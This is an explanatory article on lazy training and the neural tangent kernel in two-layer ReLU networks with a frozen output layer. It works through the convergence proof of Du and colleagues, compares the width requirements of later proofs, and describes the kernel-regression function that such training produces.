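# Lazy training with a fixed output layer: why it makes neural networks analysable and where it fails to describe feature learning

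## Which weights move: the models being compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and training changes these weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In lazy training, the weights finish so close to their starting values that the network behaves throughout like a much simpler model, one that is linear in its weights. Mathematicians understand linear models very well, so lazy training supplied some of the first proofs that ordinary training methods succeed on neural networks. Theorists often simplify further by leaving the last layer of weights, the output layer, at its random starting values and training only the layer before it. However, a network trained lazily does not develop an internal description of its inputs suited to the task, and many researchers regard that ability as central to why neural networks work so well.

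### The network and its training

The usual object of study is the two-layer network. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x), with r running from 1 to m.

The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron r has a vector w_r of d hidden weights. It applies a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation, to the inner product w_r · x, which is large when x points the same way as w_r. The most common activation in this theory is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), which outputs zero when w_r · x is negative and w_r · x itself otherwise. The output weight a_r then sets the size and sign of the neuron's contribution to the output. The factor 1/√m keeps the total at a moderate size, since m independent terms of random sign have a sum of order √m. Other factors are possible, and one can also multiply the whole output by a constant α, the output scale.

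Training starts from random weights. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, draw each w_r from a standard Gaussian distribution and set each a_r to +1 or −1 at random. Given n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, they measure the error by the square loss,

L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

Gradient descent lowers this loss by moving every trained weight a small step in the direction of steepest decrease, again and again. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path governed by a differential equation. It removes the step size from the analysis. For a hidden weight vector in a ReLU network the equation is

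dw_r/dt = (a_r/√m) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i,

where the sum takes in only those inputs on which neuron r is active. A neuron with a_r = +1 therefore moves towards inputs whose predictions are too low and away from inputs whose predictions are too high, and a neuron with a_r = −1 does the reverse. If the output layer stays fixed, each neuron keeps its sign for good. The factor 1/√m also has a consequence here: the wider the network, the more slowly any single neuron moves.

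### What counts as learning a feature

For an input x, the m hidden responses σ(w_1 · x), …, σ(w_m · x) make up the network's representation of x. A feature is one of these responses or a combination of them, and it is useful when it isolates what the answer depends on. Suppose the label depends on a single direction u in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A randomly drawn unit vector has an inner product with u of about 0.03 in size, so at the start nearly every neuron's weight vector is almost perpendicular to u. A network that learns features can turn its hidden weights towards u, while one that cannot has to build its answer from neurons that are poorly aligned with u.

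The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of one among its open problems. The paper says everybody accepts a minimum condition for feature learning, which is that the hidden activations on a given input must differ from their initial values. This is too weak for a network of finite size, because almost any training of the hidden weights changes the activations a little. By a sharper test, a network learns features if its hidden activations, and with them the tangent kernel defined below, change by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width m grows. One can check this by training the same network at several widths and comparing the activations before and after. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for learning anything useful, since activations can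 change in ways that do not help with the task.

A wide network can fit its data while its hidden responses hardly change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) observe in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the individual changes shrink with width while their collective effect remains significant. Suppose the response of each of the m neurons shifts by about 1/√m, in whichever direction, given its output weight, moves f toward the label. The output layer scales each shift by another 1/√m, so each neuron changes f by about 1/m, and all m neurons together change it by order one, which is enough to reach the label.

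### Kernels, linearisation and the tangent kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product φ(x) · φ(x′) for some fixed list of features φ. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by a weighted sum over the n training inputs, f(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i). It finds the n coefficients c_i by solving n linear equations, often with a small penalty that keeps the solution from growing too large, so there are no bad local minima. The quality of the predictions depends on k, but in the standard method the user chooses k before looking at the labels and never revises it.

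The link to neural networks runs through the linearised model. This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights, taken around their initial values w_r(0). Write f_0 for the network at initialisation. For a ReLU network with a fixed output layer the expansion reads

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + (1/√m) Σ_r a_r s_r(x) x · (w_r − w_r(0)),

where s_r(x) is 1 if neuron r was active on x at the start and 0 if it was not. The initial weights set these switches once and for all. Moving w_r afterwards alters how strongly the neuron contributes where it is on, but never where it is on. The model is linear in the weights and still non-linear in x, because the switches differ from one input to the next. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, stress this point, since "linearised network" is easily misread as a network with its activations removed.

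Now follow the prediction at one input x while gradient flow trains the original network. Example i pushes the weights along the gradient of f(x_i), in proportion to its current error. The effect of that push on f(x) is the inner product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), and df(x)/dt = Σ_i K(x, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i)),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the trained weights. K is the tangent kernel, usually abbreviated NTK for neural tangent kernel. Its values on the training inputs form an n by n table, the Gram matrix H. The equation holds exactly, for wide and narrow networks alike. The difficulty is that the gradients depend on the weights, so K itself changes as training goes on. In the linearised model the gradients keep their initial values and K is constant. Training that model to the end then amounts to kernel regression with K, fitted to whatever the initial network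 left unexplained, y_i − f_0(x_i).

Chizat and colleagues split the tangent kernel of a two-layer network into a part for each layer:

K_hidden(x, x′) = (x · x′) (1/m) Σ_r a_r² σ′(w_r · x) σ′(w_r · x′)

K_output(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r · x) σ(w_r · x′)

Training only the hidden weights gives K_hidden, training only the output weights gives K_output, and training both gives their sum. When every a_r is +1 or −1, its square is 1, so for a ReLU network K_hidden is x · x′ times the share of neurons active on both inputs. For two perpendicular inputs of length one, K_hidden is exactly zero, so if only the hidden weights train, an error on one input has no immediate effect on the prediction at the other. At large width and with Gaussian hidden weights, K_output between the same two inputs is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, compared with 0.5 between an input and itself. If only the output weights train,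 an error on one input therefore moves the prediction at the other about a third as much as it moves the prediction at that input.

Any smooth network follows its linearised model for a short while after training begins. Chizat and colleagues reserve the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. The tangent kernel then hardly changes, and by the test above the network learns no features. The opposite case is called the rich, or feature-learning, regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the kernel in this regime as evolving towards the target function, and adds that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from Chizat's work, the same network of 200 hidden neurons is lazy or rich depending only on the constant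 that multiplies its output.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What training changes | Convex problem? | Can the features change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-feature model | Output weights a_r only | Yes | No: the hidden weights keep their random values |
| Fixed output layer | Hidden weights w_r only | No | Yes, by an amount that depends on scale and width |
| Both layers trained | Hidden and output weights | No | Yes, by an amount that depends on scale and width |
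| Linearised model | Displacements of the weights from their initial values | Yes | No: the initial gradients serve as features throughout |

A problem is convex if, on the straight line between any two settings of the weights, the loss never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends. Every local minimum is then a global one. The square loss is convex as a function of the predictions, so any model whose predictions are linear in the trained weights gives a convex problem. The models in the two middle rows do not. If such a network fits the data perfectly, swapping the hidden weights of two neurons with the same output weight leaves the function unchanged and so gives a second perfect solution. Halfway between the two settings, both neurons have the average of the two weight vectors, and the network generally computes a different function and fits the data worse. The loss is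 then higher at the midpoint than at either end, which convexity rules out.

"Freezing a layer" can mean either the first row or the second. Du and colleagues remark that a wide enough network can reach zero training loss with either layer frozen, but that the learned functions differ. The term "random feature model" is also ambiguous. Chizat and colleagues use it for the linearised two-layer network, because the network's gradients at initialisation are themselves random features. Here it refers only to the first row, where the features are the hidden responses. That model is already linear in the weights it trains, so linearising it involves no approximation.

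These ideas arose separately and for different purposes. Rahimi and Recht introduced random features in 2007, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, to make kernel methods faster. They replaced the kernel with a random map into a modest number of dimensions and fitted a linear model on top. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, one version matched the 2.2% error of an exact kernel machine in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. In June 2018, Jacot and colleagues introduced the tangent kernel for networks of any depth and proved that it becomes constant during training as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. In December of that year, Chizat and colleagues introduced the term "lazy training" and argued that almost any parametric model, not only a wide neural network, will show the same effect at a suitable scale.

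### Frozen and lazy are separate choices

The main theorem of Du and colleagues, probably the most familiar convergence proof of this kind, concerns a network that is both frozen (its output weights stay at +1 or −1) and lazy (every hidden weight vector stays near its starting point). The network stays close to its linearised model because it is very wide, not because its output layer is frozen. Freezing and laziness can each occur without the other.

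In the same paper, Du and colleagues also train both layers together and prove the same rate of convergence, though the required width is larger by a logarithmic factor. The Gram matrix again stays close to its initial value, so training the output weights as well does not make the network less lazy. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the tangent kernel is richer than that of a random-feature model when both layers are trainable, but that the lazy limit is still "a fixed-feature theory".

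A network with a frozen output layer can avoid lazy training if the sum over neurons is divided by m instead of √m, a choice known as mean-field scaling. Each output weight a_r is still frozen at +1 or −1, and it appears in the equation for dw_r/dt only as a sign, so it does not limit how far w_r can move. Only the hidden weights can change to fit the data, and each neuron's shift now enters the output with a factor of 1/m. For the output to change by an amount of order one, the hidden responses must therefore also shift by order one on average, whatever the width.

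So when a theorem about a frozen-output network describes a model that learns no features, the frozen layer does not by itself explain why. One has to examine the scale and the width first.

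## How freezing the output layer makes convergence provable

The loss of a two-layer ReLU network is not convex in the hidden weights, and it has kinks where the gradient does not exist. For such functions, the general theory of gradient descent guarantees only that it reaches a stationary point, where the loss may still be large. Yet in 2016 Zhang and colleagues found that gradient methods could drive the training loss to zero even on a dataset whose labels had been replaced with random ones. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent does this whenever a two-layer network is wide enough, and their proof shows what the width and the frozen output layer each contribute.

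The setting is the network of the previous section, with its output weights frozen at +1 or −1. Every input has length one and every label is bounded by a constant. Write u(t) for the list of the n predictions on the training inputs at time t, and y for the list of labels. The theorem concerns gradient flow. If m is at least of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴ δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights,

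‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ_0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖² for all t ≥ 0.

Here λ_0 is a positive number that depends only on the training inputs.

### From weights to predictions

Many earlier analyses followed the weights, whose motion is hard to describe. Du and colleagues follow the n predictions instead. The tangent-kernel equation, applied at the training inputs, gives

du/dt = H(t)(y − u(t)),

H_ij(t) = (x_i · x_j) × (the share of neurons active on both x_i and x_j at time t).

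An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If H were constant, the part of the error along each eigenvector would decay exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. When H varies one can still differentiate the squared error:

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −2 λ_min(H(t)) ‖y − u‖²,

where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. H is a table of inner products, so no eigenvalue is negative and the loss never rises. Training can stall, however, if an eigenvalue reaches zero while some error remains in that direction. The rest of the proof consists in keeping λ_min(H(t)) away from zero.

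### The Gram matrix at the start

H depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, the record of which neurons are active on which inputs. For a Gaussian weight vector, the probability of being active on two inputs at an angle θ (in radians) is (π − θ)/(2π). As m grows, H(0) therefore approaches a fixed matrix H^∞ with entries

H^∞_ij = cos θ_ij × (π − θ_ij)/(2π),

and λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of this limit.

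Du and colleagues show that λ_0 is positive if no two inputs are parallel. Each input x_i defines a function of w that equals x_i where w · x_i ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. The entries of H^∞ are the average inner products of these functions, so λ_0 can be zero only if some linear combination of them, with coefficients c_i that are not all zero, is zero for almost every w. The function for x_i jumps by x_i across the plane w · x_i = 0. If no other input is parallel to x_i, this plane contains a point that lies on none of the other n − 1 planes. Near that point all the other functions are constant and cannot cancel the jump, so c_i must be zero, and the same holds for every i. The assumption is mild, because two inputs of length one are parallel only if they are identical or opposite, and no function can fit two identical inputs with different labels.

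At finite width, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, so it lies within about √(log(n/δ)/m) of its limit. A width of order n² log(n/δ)/λ_0² is enough to keep λ_min(H(0)) above ¾λ_0. The sixth power of n in the theorem comes from bounding how far H moves from H(0) during training.

### Why the Gram matrix hardly changes

Suppose that λ_min(H) has stayed at or above λ_0/2 up to now. The error ‖y − u(s)‖ has then shrunk at least as fast as e^(−λ_0 s/2). A single weight vector moves at a speed of at most

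(1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i(s)| ≤ √(n/m) ‖y − u(s)‖,

and integrating this over time bounds the distance it can travel:

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ_0).

(The published lemma omits the factor 2, although the matching lemma for joint training includes it. The factor does not change the order of the required width.) The bound does not grow with t because the error that drives the weights decays exponentially. The theorem can therefore cover training of any duration, whereas the infinite-width result of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler covers a finite training time.

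Small weight movements change few activations. At the start, w_r · x_i is a standard Gaussian variable, and moving w_r by at most R can change its sign only if it lies within R of zero, which has probability below 0.8R. Each entry of H therefore changes by at most 1.6R in expectation. Du and colleagues add up the changes over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. This gives ‖H − H(0)‖ ≤ 1.6 n²R/δ, which is below λ_0/4 if R is a small enough constant times δλ_0/n². λ_min(H) then stays above λ_0/2.

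The bound on movement assumes a well-behaved H, and the bound on H assumes small movement. The proof avoids circularity by choosing m so large that the guaranteed distance is strictly smaller than R. If some weight vector ever moved by exactly R, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until that moment, every weight vector would have been within R of its start, so λ_min(H) would have been at least λ_0/2. The movement bound would then imply that the vector had moved by less than R, which is a contradiction. The small movements, the stable Gram matrix and the exponential decay therefore persist for all time.

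For the guaranteed distance to be below R, m must exceed a constant times n⁵‖y − u(0)‖²/(λ_0⁴δ²). The initial squared error is a sum of n terms of constant average size, so a second use of Markov's inequality bounds it by a constant times n/δ. Substituting this bound gives a required width of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³).

Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, so a neuron may cross its kink during a step. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the neurons whose activation cannot change within distance R from those whose activation might, and treat the contribution of the second group as a small disturbance. With η of order λ_0/n² or smaller, each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ_0/2, and the order of the required width does not change.

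### Two inputs at sixty degrees

For two inputs of length one at an angle of 60 degrees, the diagonal entries of H^∞ are 1/2. A neuron is active on both inputs with probability 1/3 and their inner product is 1/2, so the off-diagonal entries are 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The eigenvalues are 2/3, along (1, 1), and 1/3, along (1, −1), so λ_0 = 1/3. The network therefore learns equal labels twice as fast as opposite ones.

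Suppose the labels are (1, −1), which is the slow case, the initial output is zero, and m = 10,000. If H stays at its limit, the error is (1, −1) e^(−t/3). Each weight vector then moves at a speed of at most 2e^(−t/3)/100, so it travels at most 0.06 over the whole of training. The proof uses only the fact that the smallest eigenvalue stays above half its limit, which doubles the bound to 0.12.

The actual movements are smaller. A neuron active on both inputs moves a total of 0.03 along x_1 − x_2, which has length one at this angle, and a neuron active on only one input moves the same distance along that input. The remaining third of the neurons are active on neither input and do not move. These small shifts are still enough to fit the labels. About 3,333 neurons are active on both inputs, and each raises the output at x_1 by 0.015/100. About 1,667 are active on x_1 alone, and each raises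 it by 0.03/100. Together they raise it by 1, the required amount.

With movements of at most 0.06, fewer than 5% of the neurons can change their activation on a given input, and no entry of H changes by much more than 0.05, so the proof's description of training is roughly accurate at this width. However, the formal argument requires a far larger width. With its constants written out and a failure probability of 0.1, R must be about 0.0013, and for two training examples the guaranteed distance falls below that only at around 85 million neurons.

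### What the frozen output layer contributes

The frozen layer enters the proof in three places. Because a_r² = 1, every neuron counts equally in H, and H is a function of the activation pattern alone. The gradient of the output with respect to w_r is either zero or a_r x/√m, so its length never exceeds 1/√m, however far training has gone. And there is only one kernel term to control. If the output weights train as well, a_r affects the speed of w_r, the response of neuron r affects the speed of a_r, and the equation for the predictions becomes

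du/dt = (H(t) + G(t))(y − u),

where G holds the values of K_output, the output layer's part of the tangent kernel, on the training inputs.

The proof still works when both layers are trained. G, like H, is a matrix of inner products, so it can only speed up the decay of the error, and Du and colleagues drop it from the inequality. They then have to show that each a_r stays within about λ_0/(16n²) of its initial value, since H now weights each neuron by a_r². The speed of a_r is proportional to hidden responses, which have no fixed upper limit because they start as Gaussian values with the negatives set to zero. With high probability, however, the largest of the mn initial responses is at most 3√log(mn/δ). This bound is why joint training adds a factor of log(m/δ) to the required width.

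Freezing the output layer is therefore only a convenience in this theorem. A later and sharper analysis, *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022), also supports this. It lets the two layers train at different rates, and its width condition is the same up to logarithmic factors whether the output layer is frozen or both layers train at the same rate.

### Other proofs that freeze layers

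*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) contains a related proof for classification and appeared two months before Du and colleagues' paper. The network has one hidden layer and one output for each class. Li and Liang train only the hidden weights and leave the Gaussian output weights at their initial values, "to simplify the analysis". The loss is the cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the correct class.

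Li and Liang observed that few activations change while a wide network trains. Du and colleagues later relied on the same observation but used it differently. Li and Liang compare the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if each neuron kept its initial activation on each input. They show that the two agree for most neurons over a limited number of steps, and that the pseudo gradient is large unless the error is already small, so the loss has to fall. But the guaranteed progress per step shrinks with the target error ε, so a smaller error takes more steps, and keeping the gradients in agreement for more steps takes more neurons. The required width is therefore polynomial in 1/ε, and the theorem does not guarantee zero loss at any finite width. Du and colleagues avoid this because the loss in their proof decays exponentially, which limits how far the weights move in total. Unlike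 Du and colleagues, Li and Liang also bound the error on new data, for classes made of well-separated clusters.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) analyses deep networks whose input and output matrices keep their random initial values, so that only the matrices between hidden layers train. The proof shows that while the weights are near their starting values, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the loss, so no stationary point nearby has a positive loss. A second result limits how much the ReLU's kinks can disrupt a gradient descent step. Together, these results imply that gradient descent reaches a global minimum before the weights leave this neighbourhood. The width has to be polynomial in n, the number of layers L and 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest distance between two inputs.

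Allen-Zhu and colleagues freeze the output layer so that the network has to fit the data by training its hidden layers, not to shorten the proof. In some parameter ranges, training all the layers together amounts to training only the last one, which is a convex problem. A convergence theorem for joint training could then be true for the uninteresting reason that this problem is convex. They add that their result extends to training every layer, so here too convergence does not depend on the freeze.

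### How much width the proofs need

For n = 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10²² neurons, ignoring any hidden constant. The factor n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The eigenvalues of H^∞ average 1/2, so the smallest, λ_0, is at most 1/2 and the factor 1/λ_0⁴ is at least 16. The failure probability contributes another factor of 1,000.

The theorem requires networks too wide to test in experiments, but the mechanism behind it can be tested on narrower ones. Du and colleagues drew 1,000 random inputs from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave them random Gaussian labels and ran 100 passes of gradient descent on networks of several widths. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of activations changed, and the largest distance that any weight vector moved was smaller. All three trends agree with the proof, but they do not show that anything close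 to n⁶ neurons is necessary.

The eigenvalue λ_0 can itself depend on n, which adds further powers of n to the width requirement. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, show that λ_0 is at least of order ρ/n². Without a better bound for the data, the requirement of Du and colleagues becomes n¹⁴/ρ⁴. The deep-network proof of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires even more, n²⁴L¹²/ρ⁸ for a single output. Zou and Gu reduce this to n⁸L¹²/ρ⁴ by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a tighter bound on how far the weights move.

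For two-layer networks, much of the excess in the required width came from loose inequalities. *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) keeps the structure of the original proof and changes only the probability estimates. Du and colleagues had bounded the norm of a matrix by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is accurate only when at most one entry is non-zero. They had also used Markov's inequality, which introduces a factor of 1/δ each time and does not use the independence of the m neurons. Inequalities that use this independence reduce n⁶ to n⁴ and replace the powers of 1/δ with powers of log(n/δ). When the inputs are close to perpendicular, the required width can fall to about n².

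Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, state the required network size in parameters instead of neurons. They also train only the hidden weights, and fix half of the output weights at a positive constant and the other half at its negative. For random inputs with n between d and a constant times d², and a smooth activation, they need md, the number of hidden weights, to be of order n². For the ReLU they need √(md) to be of order n²/d. For a given relative accuracy, the number of steps is proportional to n/d, compared with n²/λ_0² in the theorem of Du and colleagues. With n = 1,000 and d = 100, these factors are 10 and at least four million, respectively.

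These papers make different assumptions, so their conditions are hard to compare. Razborov restates several of them for the same setting, random inputs on the unit sphere with n much larger than d, where λ_0 is of constant order. The table shows the conditions for training only the hidden layer, evaluated at n = 1,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Required width m | n = 1,000, d = 100 |
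|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/d² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ |
| Razborov | the larger of n and (n/d)⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Conjectured limit | n/d | 10 |

Razborov gets the improvement by counting changed activations more carefully. A network can leave the lazy regime if many activations change overall, or if fewer change but they are concentrated on a few inputs. The condition m > (n/d)⁴ rules out the first case, and m > n rules out the second. In the last row of the table, the network has as many hidden weights as there are examples. With far fewer weights, no setting of them can fit arbitrary labels. Several researchers have conjectured that gradient descent succeeds almost down to one hidden weight per example.

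Classification allows a different kind of bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use the same network as Du and colleagues, with the same frozen output weights, but labels of +1 or −1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))). The network no longer has to hit n exact values. It only has to put each output on the correct side of zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of H^∞ drops out of the analysis and a margin γ takes its place. Roughly, γ measures how strongly a single shift of the hidden weights, with a fixed allowance for each neuron, can push all n outputs of the linearised model towards their correct signs at once. The required width is of order

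(log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε)) / γ⁸,

where ε is the target error. It grows only logarithmically with n if γ stays fixed.

That condition matters because Ji and Telgarsky prove that for random labels γ is, with probability 0.9, at most 1/√(20n). The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least (20n)⁴, so the bound again grows at least as fast as n⁴. The bound is therefore useful when the labels are strongly related to the inputs, but it is no improvement for the arbitrary labels that the square-loss theorems allow. The constants are also large. Even at γ = 1/2, the largest value the definition permits, the theorem needs about two billion neurons for n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01.

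Some dependence on γ is unavoidable for this method of proof. Ji and Telgarsky give an example in which the label follows an exclusive-or rule on two of the d input coordinates, and γ is at least 1/(60d). If the network has fewer than about √d/4 neurons, then with probability 1/2 its linearised model cannot separate even four of the points. Gradient descent on the real network might still succeed in that case, but proving it would require an analysis outside the lazy regime. For deep networks, *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) obtains a similar logarithmic dependence on n, again provided that a large fraction of the training data is well separated.

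Razborov considers the objection that all this work concerns a regime in which networks learn no useful features, and finds it "not … entirely unfounded". He replies that mathematicians usually approach a hard problem by building tools on its simpler cases, and that for regression the evidence of convergence outside the lazy regime was, in 2022, fragmentary or empirical. In his own experiments on synthetic data, gradient descent converged well outside the lazy regime, and he concludes that the true limit may lie close to n = md. If so, there is a wide range of network sizes at which training succeeds although the Gram matrix does not stay near its initial value, and the argument of Du and colleagues does not apply there.

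## What the frozen-output network learns

The convergence proof shows that a wide enough network fits its n training examples, but it does not determine the network's predictions at other inputs. A wide network has far more hidden weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data but give different predictions at other inputs. In lazy training, gradient flow converges to one of these settings, and the resulting function has an explicit formula.

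### The nearest weights that fit

In the linearised model, the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to the hidden weights is a constant vector g_i with md entries. Gradient flow only ever moves the weights along combinations of g_1, …, g_n, so the total displacement from initialisation is also such a combination, Δ = Σ_i c_i g_i. The inner product of g_i and g_j is H_ij, so this displacement changes the n training predictions by Hc. Fitting the labels therefore requires

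c = H⁻¹(y − u(0)),

where u(0) lists the initial predictions on the training inputs. Any other displacement that fits the data must differ from Δ by a vector perpendicular to all n gradients, since otherwise the predictions would change. By Pythagoras's theorem, that other displacement is longer than Δ. Gradient flow thus ends at the fitting weights nearest to initialisation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove this for a broad class of losses, including the sum of the errors, each raised to any fixed power above 1. The weights follow different paths under different losses in this class but reach the same endpoint. The result does not cover cross-entropy, because no finite weights minimise it.

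The prediction at a new input x changes by the inner product of Δ with the gradient at x, which gives

f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (y − u(0)),

where k(x) lists the kernel values K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n). This is kernel regression with the tangent kernel and no penalty. If training stops at time t, one more factor appears:

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (I − e^(−tH)) (y − u(0)).

The error along each eigenvector decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so by time t the network has learned little of any pattern whose eigenvalue is well below 1/t. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. In their analysis, the large eigenvalues belong to global features of the data and the smallest to the noise added to individual training images. A lazily trained model therefore learns to generate new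 images long before it begins to reproduce its training set.

### The offset left by the initial network

With Gaussian hidden weights and an input of length one, f_0(x) has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at every width. That is comparable to labels of +1 and −1. Training cancels this random output completely on the training inputs but only partly elsewhere. What remains at x is

f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ u(0),

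the error that kernel regression would make if it tried to learn the function f_0 from its values at the n training inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that this remainder increases the expected squared error if the initial function averages to zero over its random draws and the kernel stays the same across them. A frozen layer of random signs meets both conditions exactly: reversing every sign reverses f_0, while K_hidden contains only a_r² and does not change.

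Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show how the offset limits what a very wide network can learn from n training examples when all its layers train. For data spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere, the squared error can fall no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. At that rate, halving the error when d = 10 takes about 20 times as many examples. Practical networks also start from random non-zero outputs, yet they do well on high-dimensional data, so Chen and colleagues suggest that tangent-kernel theory may not explain these networks' performance.

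Theorists usually remove the offset. One method pairs each neuron with a copy that has the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight. The two outputs cancel at the start, but both neurons still contribute to the kernel. Another method multiplies the initial hidden weights by a small constant κ. Whether a ReLU neuron is active depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so f_0 shrinks by the factor κ and H(0) stays the same. However, a small change in the weights now switches more neurons on or off, and the convergence theorem requires a width 1/κ² times larger. A third method averages the predictions of many independently initialised networks, since their average offset tends to zero, as Halverson (2024) notes in *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*.

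### What each layer contributes to the kernel

For a wide ReLU network and two inputs of length one at an angle θ, K_hidden equals the entry of H^∞ given earlier, (π − θ) cos θ / (2π). K_output has one more term:

K_output = K_hidden + sin θ / (2π)

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives the same expressions multiplied by two. The kernel of the frozen-output network, K_hidden, differs from that of the random-feature model, K_output, only by the sine term, but this term affects which functions each model can learn.

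The two kernels can be compared by writing a function on the sphere as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are waves of frequency k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each kernel has an eigenvalue for each frequency. A function's squared norm is the sum of each wave's squared size divided by its eigenvalue, and the functions with finite norm form the kernel's function space. Bietti and Mairal show that the eigenvalues of K_hidden fall as k^(−d) and those of K_output as k^(−(d+2)), so K_hidden dominates at high frequencies when both layers train. The two kernels also have non-zero eigenvalues at the same frequencies, so adding K_output to K_hidden adds no new functions and changes the squared norms by at most a constant factor. Freezing the output layer therefore does not shrink the function space in the lazy regime.

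Freezing the hidden layer shrinks the set of functions that the network can represent with finite norm. When the hidden weights are trained, d/2 bounded derivatives are enough to guarantee that an even function, one with g(−x) = g(x), has finite norm. The corresponding guarantee for the random-feature model, where the hidden weights are frozen, requires d/2 + 1.

The larger space contains rougher functions. Moving a hidden weight vector changes the output only where that neuron is active, so the change begins abruptly at the neuron's boundary. A random-feature model instead adds up continuous responses. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the distance between their feature vectors is about √(θ/π) under K_hidden and θ/√2 under K_output. At 0.01 radians, these distances are 0.056 and 0.007. Bietti and Mairal describe this as a trade-off between approximation and smoothness, and suggest that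 the rougher kernel may help when data are plentiful and hurt when they are scarce.

Neither kernel can represent waves of odd frequency above 1. The ReLU satisfies σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, so the network in this theory always computes a linear function plus an even one, whether or not training is lazy. The usual remedy is to give each neuron a bias, a trainable constant added before the activation. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the eigenvalues then decay as k^(−d) at all frequencies. High frequencies remain slow to learn because, according to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), the number of training steps for a single wave is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Doubling the frequency therefore multiplies training time by about 2^d, or roughly 1,000 when d = 10.

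### Predicting at a third input

Take the earlier pair of inputs at 60 degrees with labels (1, −1), and suppose the initial output is zero. The labels lie along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue 1/3, so c = (3, −3) and the trained network computes

f(x) = 3K_hidden(x, x_1) − 3K_hidden(x, x_2).

If the third input is at 60 degrees to x_1 and 90 degrees to x_2, the kernel values are 1/6 and 0, and the prediction is 0.5. The other kernels give different predictions, although all three models fit the two training labels exactly.

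| Weights trained | K at 0° | K at 60° | K at 90° | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden only | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.159 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.159 | 0.59 |

So freezing a layer changes the predictions even when it doesn't change the function space. The offset from the initial network's output can change them more. If that output were 0 at both training inputs and 0.6 at the third input, the frozen-output prediction there would be 1.1 instead of 0.5.

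### A generalisation bound that depends on the labels

When the initial output is zero, the squared length of the displacement Δ is cᵀHc = yᵀH⁻¹y. The weights have to move further to give similar inputs different labels than to give them the same label. For the two inputs above, the squared length is 6 with labels (1, −1) and 3 with labels (1, 1).

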